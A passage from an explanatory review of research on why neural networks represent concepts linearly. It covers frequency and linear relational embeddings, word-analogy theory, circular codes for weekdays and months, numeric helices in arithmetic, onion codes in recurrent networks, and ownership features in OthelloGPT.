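If frequency and linearity are closely linked, the quality of a model's LREs should make it possible to estimate how often a word appeared in its training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to make this estimate. They trained it on data from one language model and tested it on another, using relations left out of the forest's training. The table shows how often the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count.

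| Count to estimate | Tested on | LRE measures | Log-probabilities | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

For objects in GPT-J, LRE measures were much more informative than the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their advantage was smaller in the other direction. For co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, LRE measures were barely better than always predicting the average count, which already works well because most of these counts are close together. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 7 to 17 percentage points.

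Co-occurrence has the strongest correlation with causality but is the harder count to estimate. Both can be true because the correlation compares averages over whole relations, while the random forest has to estimate counts for individual pairs. Those estimates can be erratic. In GPT-J's training data, the object "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

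Merullo and colleagues present these estimates partly to compensate for being unable to make causal claims. But a good estimate only shows that two quantities are correlated, regardless of which one is used to predict the other.

### Why the cause is still open

Relations that appear often in text differ from rare ones in other ways too. The names of countries and capitals are common and appear in many kinds of sentences, and writers usually mention them in a few standard ways. Stars and constellations have unusual names and appear mostly in specialised texts. Any of these differences could affect an LRE even if the number of co-occurrences did not.

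To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to train copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often a relation appears. They could add sentences until stars and constellations co-occur 2,000 times instead of 21, or remove sentences about capitals until only a few remain. For each sentence they remove, they would add others that contain the same words separately, to keep each word's frequency the same. Merullo and colleagues did not run such an experiment because of the cost of training.

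A further comparison could test whether total exposure or the log-odds matters more. One model would see more examples of a relation with the same ratios between possible answers, and another would see the original number of examples with different ratios. If only the first change improved the LRE, total exposure would matter more than the log-odds.

### Conditions for linear word analogies

Training word vectors takes modest compute, so researchers can retrain them many times on edited versions of a corpus and measure the effect. Word2vec, the best-known method, learns a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near one another. The vectors approximately reproduce a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance.

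Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked out when an analogy such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" holds exactly. If the vectors reproduce the table without error, it holds exactly when

p(w | king) / p(w | queen) = p(w | man) / p(w | woman)

for every word w in the vocabulary. For example, if "crown" is 1.5 times as likely near "king" as near "queen", it must also be 1.5 times as likely near "man" as near "woman". The creators of GloVe had already conjectured this corpus version of the log-odds argument.

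Ethayarajh and colleagues also derive that, under some further assumptions, the distance between the vectors for x and y depends only on p(x | y) · p(y | x). The step from "king" to "queen" can then equal the step from "man" to "woman" only if this product is the same for both pairs. If p(queen | king) is 0.02 and p(king | queen) is 0.05, their product is 0.001, so the product for "man" and "woman" must also be 0.001 for the steps to be equal.

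Ethayarajh and colleagues compared 14 kinds of analogy using word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They looked at the product of two probabilities for each word pair, that of the first word given the second and that of the second given the first. Accuracy was lower when the logarithm of this product varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. But how often the paired words occurred together predicted accuracy about as well. Across all 14 kinds, their figures give a correlation of about 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the median number of co-occurrences. For example, analogies between well-known countries and their capitals, with a median of 3,436.5 co-occurrences, were right 95.4% of the time, while those between countries and their currencies, with a median of 19, were right 9.2% of the time.

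They attribute the effect of frequency to noise. Word2vec reproduces the PMI of frequent pairs more accurately, so a relation may satisfy the exact conditions and still produce poor analogies if its pairs are rare. This is compatible with the log-odds account, because on this explanation frequency affects how well the vectors match the ratios rather than which directions the ratios imply.

### How attributes produce parallel directions

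Real text never satisfies the ratio condition exactly. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, developed a model that shows how much error the analogies can tolerate. Each word is a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and every attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In a simple case, sharing an attribute multiplies the chance of co-occurring by 1.5, and differing in it multiplies the chance by 0.5. Two attributes then give these values:

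| Pair | What they share | Co-occurrence relative to chance | Logarithm (PMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king, king | both | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| king, man | gender | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| king, queen | royalty | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| king, woman | neither | 0.25 | −1.39 |

If dot products between word vectors match the logarithms, apart from a constant shared by all words, the cosine between the two gender directions is exactly 1. Taking the logarithm turns the product of two effects into a sum, so gender contributes the same amount among royals as among ordinary people.

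If the dot products match the second-to-last column instead, the result depends on the number of dimensions. With three dimensions, the vectors keep only a constant, royalty and gender, and the cosine is again 1. A fourth dimension adds the interaction between royalty and gender, and the cosine falls to 1/3. Fitting the table more accurately therefore makes the directions less parallel. On Wikipedia, vectors based on the logarithms also gave more accurate analogies, and their accuracy levelled off at high dimensions, as the model predicts.

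Korchinski and colleagues then added random errors to the logarithms. The example above with eight attributes has 256 words, and its gender pattern has a strength (the eigenvalue in the table) of about 141. Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 change this strength by at most about 32. As the vocabulary grows, the strength of the pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, but the strength of the errors grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. Analogies also still worked when the researchers kept only 15% of the possible words, which matters because most combinations of attributes have no word in a real language.

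The ratio condition therefore only has to hold on average over many words, provided that the errors are independent. Systematic errors would not average out with more data. They would arise, for example, if male words co-occurred with "sword" and many other words only when they were royal. Korchinski and colleagues did not test errors of this kind. Their binary attributes also leave out concepts such as months, which co-occur in a cycle.

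These vectors come directly from the leading patterns in the table (its eigenvectors), without gradient descent, so parallel directions in word vectors don't require training that favours them. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, Lee and Verma, 2023) found that a simple contrastive loss on co-occurrence data also produces parallel structure.

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced the word2vec loss with a simpler approximation that gives very similar results in practice. This let them calculate both the course of training and the final vectors from the corpus statistics and the training settings. They found that the model learns orthogonal linear subspaces one at a time during training. The data-geometry account predicts this kind of sequence,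 and here the corpus statistics determine it without being fitted to the trained vectors.

### Removing the word pairs

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested whether analogies about capitals depend on sentences that mention a country together with its capital. They removed such sentences from a corpus of 3 billion tokens and retrained word2vec. They repeated this for each of 26 relations from two collections of analogies, Google and BATS.

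Removing sentences also makes the words rarer, so in a second version they replaced each removed sentence with two others, each containing one of the two words. In a stricter version, they removed and replaced every sentence that contained any two words from the relation, such as "Lisbon" and "Spain". The table gives accuracy for some relations and the averages.

| Relation | Original text | Pairs replaced | All combinations replaced |
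|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world (Google) | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Family, such as king and queen (Google) | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Countries and nationalities (Google) | 86.4% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| US cities and states (Google) | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| People and occupations (BATS) | 45.1% | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| Google average | 51.9% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| BATS average | 18.3% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

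Most of the accuracy remained even when no two words from the relation ever appeared in the same sentence, but accuracy for capitals of the world fell by about a third. Some of the new errors were near misses. For example, given "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to", the edited model ranked Barcelona and Valencia first and Madrid fifth. It had kept the link to Spain but was less able to distinguish a capital from another large city.

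For the people relation in the last BATS row, Chiang and colleagues removed all sentences containing any two of the relation's words. Accuracy fell from 45.1% to 12.0% when they didn't replace those sentences, but only to 34.9% when they did, so most of the larger drop came from having less text about each word.

The edits also removed only sentences about the word pairs in each collection. After the sentences about "king" and "queen" were removed, the corpus could still contain many about other pairs that differ in gender. The analogy test only requires the right word to be the nearest one, so it does not measure how parallel the directions remained.

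Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test without retraining. They removed the matching pairs from a table of Wikipedia co-occurrences and found only a small loss of accuracy. In their model, this is because the gender direction comes mostly from other entries, such as how often "king" and "queen" each occur near "prince" or "actress". With eight attributes, only 256 of the table's 65,536 entries concern pairs that differ in gender alone. In the proof, however, the two words in a removed pair co-occur as often as chance predicts, whereas in an edited corpus they never co-occur.

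These results count against a literal reading of Ethayarajh and colleagues' second condition. If words x and y never co-occur, p(x | y) · p(y | x) is zero, and the theory would place them infinitely far apart. The ratio condition also fails after the edit, but only for a few words w out of many thousands. The two conditions are equivalent only when the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and real vectors don't.

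The survival of analogies supports both the log-odds and data-geometry accounts, because the ratios for most words and the strongest patterns in the table stay the same. This result was known before Korchinski and colleagues built their model, and they list it among the facts the model should explain. An edit that changed the ratios would be a stronger test. Researchers could swap "he" and "she" in sentences about royalty but not in sentences about ordinary people, which would leave every word as frequent as before. The log-odds account predicts that the gender directions for royalty and for ordinary people would become less parallel.

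### Commonness and usefulness

A pattern can be common in text but do little to help a model predict the next word. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (ICML 2026) considers a fixed set of possible input patterns, which it calls interactions, and a representation with too few dimensions for all of them. Training with cross-entropy then favours patterns that are both common and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, with orthogonal patterns, each pattern's priority is its frequency multiplied by its usefulness.

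Suppose one pattern appears in 10% of contexts and reduces the loss by 0.02 each time, while another appears in 0.1% of contexts and reduces it by 1. Multiplying frequency by reduction gives averages of 0.002 and 0.001, so a model with room for only one should keep the first, although the second is 50 times as useful when it appears. In general, the theory identifies a subspace that the model should keep rather than a list of individual concepts, so a pattern that a researcher has named may be only partly inside it.

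The paper tests the theory on synthetic data, trained transformers and pretrained language models. In all three, the directions identified by the theory were the easiest to read with a linear method. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective for steering the model. The theory's predictions are more specific than a general link between frequency and linearity, but they concern how easily a probe can read a pattern, not whether its directions are parallel.

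Growth rates in the linear networks of Yang and colleagues have the same product form with a squared-error loss, so the form does not depend on cross-entropy. Such a law therefore fits the data-geometry account at least as well as a loss-based one.

It also suggests a sharper test for factual relations. Merullo and colleagues measured how often subjects and objects co-occur, but not how much the relation helps the model predict text. This could differ greatly between two relations whose subjects and objects co-occur equally often. In one of them, for instance, the object might usually come before the subject, so the model would rarely have to predict the object from the subject. If usefulness matters separately from frequency, the LRE for that relation should be worse.

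## Whether the explanations predict the exceptions

An account of why networks represent concepts linearly should help predict where they do not. The best-known exceptions are circular codes for days and months, helical codes for numbers, and "onion" codes, in which small recurrent networks mark a token's position by the size of a vector. Researchers reported the circles and the onion codes in 2024, a few months after Jiang and colleagues published the log-odds and gradient-descent arguments. The formal versions of the linear-reader and data-geometry accounts came later, so they could be written with these exceptions in mind.

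### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a language model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. A circle is likely to need many such vectors pointing in similar directions, so the researchers grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components of the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in calendar order around a circle in one group, and the months and the years of the twentieth century formed similar circles in two others. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

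A plane can also hold two unrelated one-dimensional features, so a two-dimensional plot alone is weak evidence of a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The coordinates of a point on a unit circle are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. The researchers scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on approximate versions of this test, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

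The researchers tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's token to a circle. They then moved the point for one day to the position of another, and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

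GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months correctly, about as many as guessing would get. So a model can form a circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic, which suggests that the circle comes from the text rather than from this task.

### How co-occurrence can produce a circle

Word vectors keep the strongest patterns in a table of co-occurrences, those with the largest eigenvalues. Consider a table for the four seasons in which each season has the value 4 with itself, 2 with each neighbouring season and 1 with the opposite season. The table has four patterns:

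| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying the table by one of these patterns returns the same pattern, scaled by its eigenvalue. For the second pattern, the new value for winter is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 0 = 3. Summer becomes −3, and the other two seasons stay at 0.

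Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates of the word vectors. The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate. The two patterns with eigenvalue 3 put winter at (1.22, 0), spring at (0, 1.22), summer at (−1.22, 0) and autumn at (0, −1.22). These are the corners of a square, in calendar order. The two eigenvalues are equal because no season is special, and this makes the shape a square rather than a stretched diamond. The same method gives a shape with twelve corners for the twelve months.

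Some other tables would not give a circle. If opposite seasons had the value 2, like neighbours, the eigenvalues would be 10, 2, 2 and 2, and all four seasons would be equally far apart. If opposite seasons had the value 3, the alternating pattern would have the second-largest eigenvalue, 3, and the other two patterns would each have an eigenvalue of 1. A compressed code would then put winter next to summer. The data-geometry account can therefore predict from the counts whether a circle will appear.

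*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) develops the general theory. Its main assumption is that the co-occurrence of two months, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. The main components of the word vectors are then paired sines and cosines of the time of year. The first pair completes one cycle a year and forms the circle. The next completes two cycles and forms a smaller circle, and so on. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over three months, the second circle's radius is about 56% of the first's under the paper's formula. For sequences that do not repeat, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples.

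The basic idea predates the discovery of circles in language models. As Karkada and colleagues note, Saxe and colleagues showed in 2019 that a linear network trained on synthetic cyclic data learns a circular representation. That work did not concern language, so it did not predict that text would have the required statistics.

### What the theory predicted and what it fitted

Karkada and colleagues already knew about the circles when they built their theory, so the circles are not a test of it. The detailed shape is better evidence because it depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance, which they estimated from counts in Wikipedia, not from the word vectors they wanted to explain. The predicted curves matched the word vectors well, and the months in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, formed a similar circle.

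They also derived two predictions that they present as new. Any two components of the vectors for historical years, plotted against each other, should trace a looping curve known as a Lissajous curve. A linear probe for the year should also become more accurate at a calculated rate as it receives more components. Both predictions held in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The curves have kinks at the years of the two world wars, which the researchers attribute to the large number of articles about those wars. This explanation is post hoc, but it fits the theory, since such articles break the assumption that only the distance between years matters.

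Other parts of the comparison depended more on the researchers' choices. For a map of US states, Karkada and colleagues chose two constants by eye, although they report that the result hardly depends on them. For the month vectors, they left out "May" when computing the components because it is also a verb. The theory also generally gets the overall size of the components wrong, because it assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, while the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

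Karkada and colleagues then took a Wikipedia co-occurrence table of 25,000 words and set every co-occurrence between two months to the level expected by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order. As with the word pairs that Korchinski and colleagues removed, the pattern survives in other entries of the table. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". The circle also survived when Karkada and colleagues reduced the table to the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words.

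The number words make this a useful control, because it would have counted against the theory if the choice of words hadn't mattered. But the researchers edited a table rather than retraining a language model. The edit also removed a statistic without making the theory predict a different shape. A stronger test would also change the seasonal words so that the theory predicted a different order for the months, and then train a transformer on text with those statistics.

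Modell and colleagues (2025) also reported circular codes, and they related the geometry of activations to the structure of the concept. They took that structure as given, whereas Karkada and colleagues derive it from word counts.

None of the other accounts predicted the circles. Jiang and colleagues' theorems concern binary concepts, but a day of the week has seven values. Marconato and colleagues' more general theorem permits a circle, because it requires two steps between days to be parallel only if their log-odds are proportional. Deriving a circle from log-odds would require specifying how they vary around the week, which is the kind of information the data-geometry account supplies.

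The linear-reader account also permits the days of the week to lie on a circle. If they are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a linear reader pointing towards Monday outputs 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, so a single threshold can pick out Monday. But the account does not predict the circle, because seven points equally distant from one another would be at least as easy to read.

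The gradient-descent account fits less well. In a context such as "The day after Monday is", one day is right and the other six are wrong. If such contexts alone shaped the geometry, long training should push the days towards equal distances from one another, as in neural collapse. The days instead lie on a circle, which is mild evidence that such contexts are not the only influence on the geometry.

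### What the circles do in arithmetic

The interventions of Engels and colleagues show that later layers can read the starting day or month from the circle. They do not show how those layers do the addition, such as whether a model answers "What month is six months after August?" by rotating August halfway around the circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months and found that it adds ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. To test this, the researchers copied part of the activations at layer 18 from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from a question about months into an addition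 prompt made it output the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large.

The circle for the starting month was present at that month's token throughout the model. But at the last token, where the model does the addition, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. The model therefore has a circle with the right structure for the task but does not use it to add. Feucht and colleagues studied a slightly different Llama model from the one Engels and colleagues used, and Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently.

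The sum itself has a circular code, but none of its cycles has the 12-step length that months need. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had reported helical codes for numbers in three language models during addition. A helix combines a straight axis, along which the number increases, with a circle on which its position repeats. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14 are at the same point on the circle with period 10 and 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 100.

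Short periods help the model distinguish neighbouring numbers. The numbers 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but opposite each other on the circle with period 2. When the researchers switched off two neurons that encode whether the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feedforward part of layer 18, do most of this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping only them in that part of the layer gave 86%. The neurons read their inputs through matrices, so the linear-reader account permits circular codes here too, but it doesn't explain why the codes have these particular periods.

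The data-geometry account does not yet predict them either. For a sequence such as the numbers, the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts slow waves whose lengths depend on the range of the sequence and on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. It would predict a period of 10 if numbers that differ by a multiple of ten had unusually similar statistics, for instance because they end in the same digit. Researchers could check for this in a corpus before examining a model. Until they do, decimal notation is a plausible but post hoc explanation of the periods.

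### Whether a circle is an exception at all

Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every feature lies along a line, and that activations are sums of a few features. They reject only the first. They accept that a circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

That sense is too weak to test unless one specifies the number of dimensions. Any seven points lie in a subspace of at most six dimensions, just as any three points lie in a plane. The finding about the seven days is informative because only two dimensions capture most of their arrangement.

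The answer is clearer for parallelism, where the question is whether the direction from Monday to Tuesday stays the same when the rest of the sentence changes. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) collected evidence on this for another purpose in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They took tens of thousands of short web excerpts that end in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The rest of the excerpt mainly shifted all seven days together and kept their arrangement. After they subtracted this shift, the scatter around each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

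If a context adds the same vector to every day's activation, the differences between days are the same in every context. The days of the week are then a nearly linear concept with seven values, by the definition based on parallel directions. However, the researchers measured the activations at the weekday's own token, so part of the stable arrangement may be that token's input embedding, which the residual stream carries forward.

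Parallelism fails for the concept "one day later". If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday and −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday. Its average cosine with the other six steps is −1/6. But rotating the plane by 51.4 degrees moves every day to the next, and a single matrix can do this, so "one day later" could still have a perfect LRE.

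With only four values, even this difference disappears, because the square of seasons is also a linear code for two binary concepts. One separates spring and summer from autumn and winter, and the other separates winter and spring from summer and autumn. Keeping the alternating pattern adds an interaction between the two concepts. The interaction has an eigenvalue of 1, while each concept has an eigenvalue of 3, so the formula of Yang and colleagues gives a parallelism score of (1 − 1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.5.

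Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents continuous time, because Mistral 7B placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small, at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's representation up to halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

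Time of day therefore has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday circle consists of seven separate states. This is consistent with the co-occurrence theory, which derives positions only for words that occur in text and gives no meaning to the points between them.

Curvature still matters to anyone who wants to steer a model by adding a vector. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small network that predicts images of a car in a valley. Its activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve. Moving the activations along the curve moved the car smoothly, while moving them in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images. A curved representation like this is an exception for steering, even if a linear probe can read the car's position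 from it.

### Onion codes in recurrent networks

The onion codes are a harder case for linear probes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. A GRU is a recurrent network with gates that control how much each new input changes each activation. Each network had to store the whole sequence in one vector, and while repeating it, received each of its own outputs as the next input.

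The researchers first expected each position to have its own linear subspace, and tested this by swapping subspaces between two sequences to replace the symbols at chosen positions. Next, they looked for subspaces that store pairs of neighbouring symbols. Neither approach worked in the smallest networks. They then noticed that the gates in a small network closed gradually and all together, so later symbols entered the stored vector at a smaller scale. Based on this, they tried a third intervention, which adds the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled according to the position. The table shows how often each intervention had the intended effect.

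| Number of activations | Accuracy on the task | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Scaled symbol vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In a simple example of such a code, symbol a is (1, 0), symbol b is (0, 1), and the second position is scaled to a tenth of the first. The sequence "ba" is then (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 1). The second number is larger, so the first symbol is b. After the network outputs b and removes (0, 1), only (0.1, 0) remains, so the second symbol is a. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

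No linear probe can read the second symbol directly. The four possible sequences lie on a straight line in the order aa, ab, ba, bb, so no single threshold separates those ending in a from those ending in b. But changing the second symbol from a to b adds (−0.1, 0.1) whatever the first symbol is, so the parallelism score is 1. The probe fails because the first symbol is encoded along the same direction at ten times the scale.

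In this idealised form, an onion code has parallel directions, but no linear probe can read all of it. This is the reverse of the first example with coloured shapes. The trained networks seem to be similar, because the vector that the third intervention adds depends only on the position and the two symbols. However, this intervention also worked in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code. The failure of the other two interventions distinguishes the small networks.

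In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) studied recurrent networks with 256 activations that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. They approximated the networks' stored vector by a sum of vectors, one for each combination of position and symbol. When they replaced the stored vector with this sum, the networks still gave the right output in 99.97% of cases on average. In their formula, a linear map can recover every symbol if the vectors that stand for the positions are linearly independent. The onion code in the example above fits the additive formula but does not meet this condition, because it represents each position by a single number, 1 or 0.1, and two numbers cannot be linearly independent.

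The onion codes are a problem for the strong form of the linear-reader account, because the GRU reads its stored vector through matrices, yet most of the sequence is not linearly readable from that vector. A defender can reply that no matrix has to read the second symbol until the network has removed the first. This reply makes the onion codes consistent with the theorem, but it weakens the inference from linear layers to linear concepts, because a network can prepare a concept for reading in several steps.

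The evidence supports a weaker form of the account, the general idea that a code suits the computation that reads it. Networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs learned linear codes instead. Probes without this feedback also failed on the onion networks, even when the probes were non-linear. What later steps could do with the stored vector therefore affected how the network stored the sequence. However, Csordás and colleagues did not run the comparison as a test of this account.

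The symbols were random and independent, with the same statistics for every network size, so the data alone cannot explain why only the small networks used onion codes. Limited space is a more likely reason, since 30 symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 dimensions. The data-geometry account allows the result once this limit is added, just as it allows rare relations to lack an LRE, but it did not predict that scale would replace direction. The log-odds and gradient-descent theorems do not apply because they concern the choice of the next token, not the storage of later ones.

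### Othello and the choice of feature

Sometimes an exception disappears when researchers define the feature differently. Lee and colleagues recount that in OthelloGPT, linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") reached 99%.

The two results are compatible because the colour of a piece depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. Suppose the activations contain +v for "mine" and −v for "yours". When black is about to move, changing a white piece to a black one adds 2v. When white is about to move, the same change subtracts 2v. The direction for colour therefore reverses between turns, as shape directions can under ReLU, while the direction for ownership stays the same. This is why a colour probe trained on both players' turns finds no consistent direction.

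A critic could object that supporters can defend the hypothesis after any failed test by searching for a related feature that passes. They will often find one if they try enough candidates.

The reply is that the network's task didn't call for representing colour. The network has to predict legal moves, and a move in Othello is legal if it traps the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. This rule is the same on every turn if pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours", but it needs separate versions for black and white if they are labelled by colour. On this view, the researchers had misidentified the variable the network uses, and the second probe corrected the mistake.

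The reply is convincing here because the better feature can be derived from the rules of the game without looking at any activations. Legal moves depend on which pieces belong to the player about to move, so an account based on the targets could have predicted this feature. But the better labels came only after the probes for colour had done poorly, so the result does not count as a successful prediction for any of the four accounts.

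Redefinition is also more acceptable when the new features still explain everything the network can do. In Othello they do, because ownership and the current turn together determine the colour of every piece. Redefinition would not work for the onion codes. The feature could be defined as "the symbol with the largest scale", which the network's linear output reads almost perfectly, but this would leave out the rest of the sequence, which the network also stores and later repeats.
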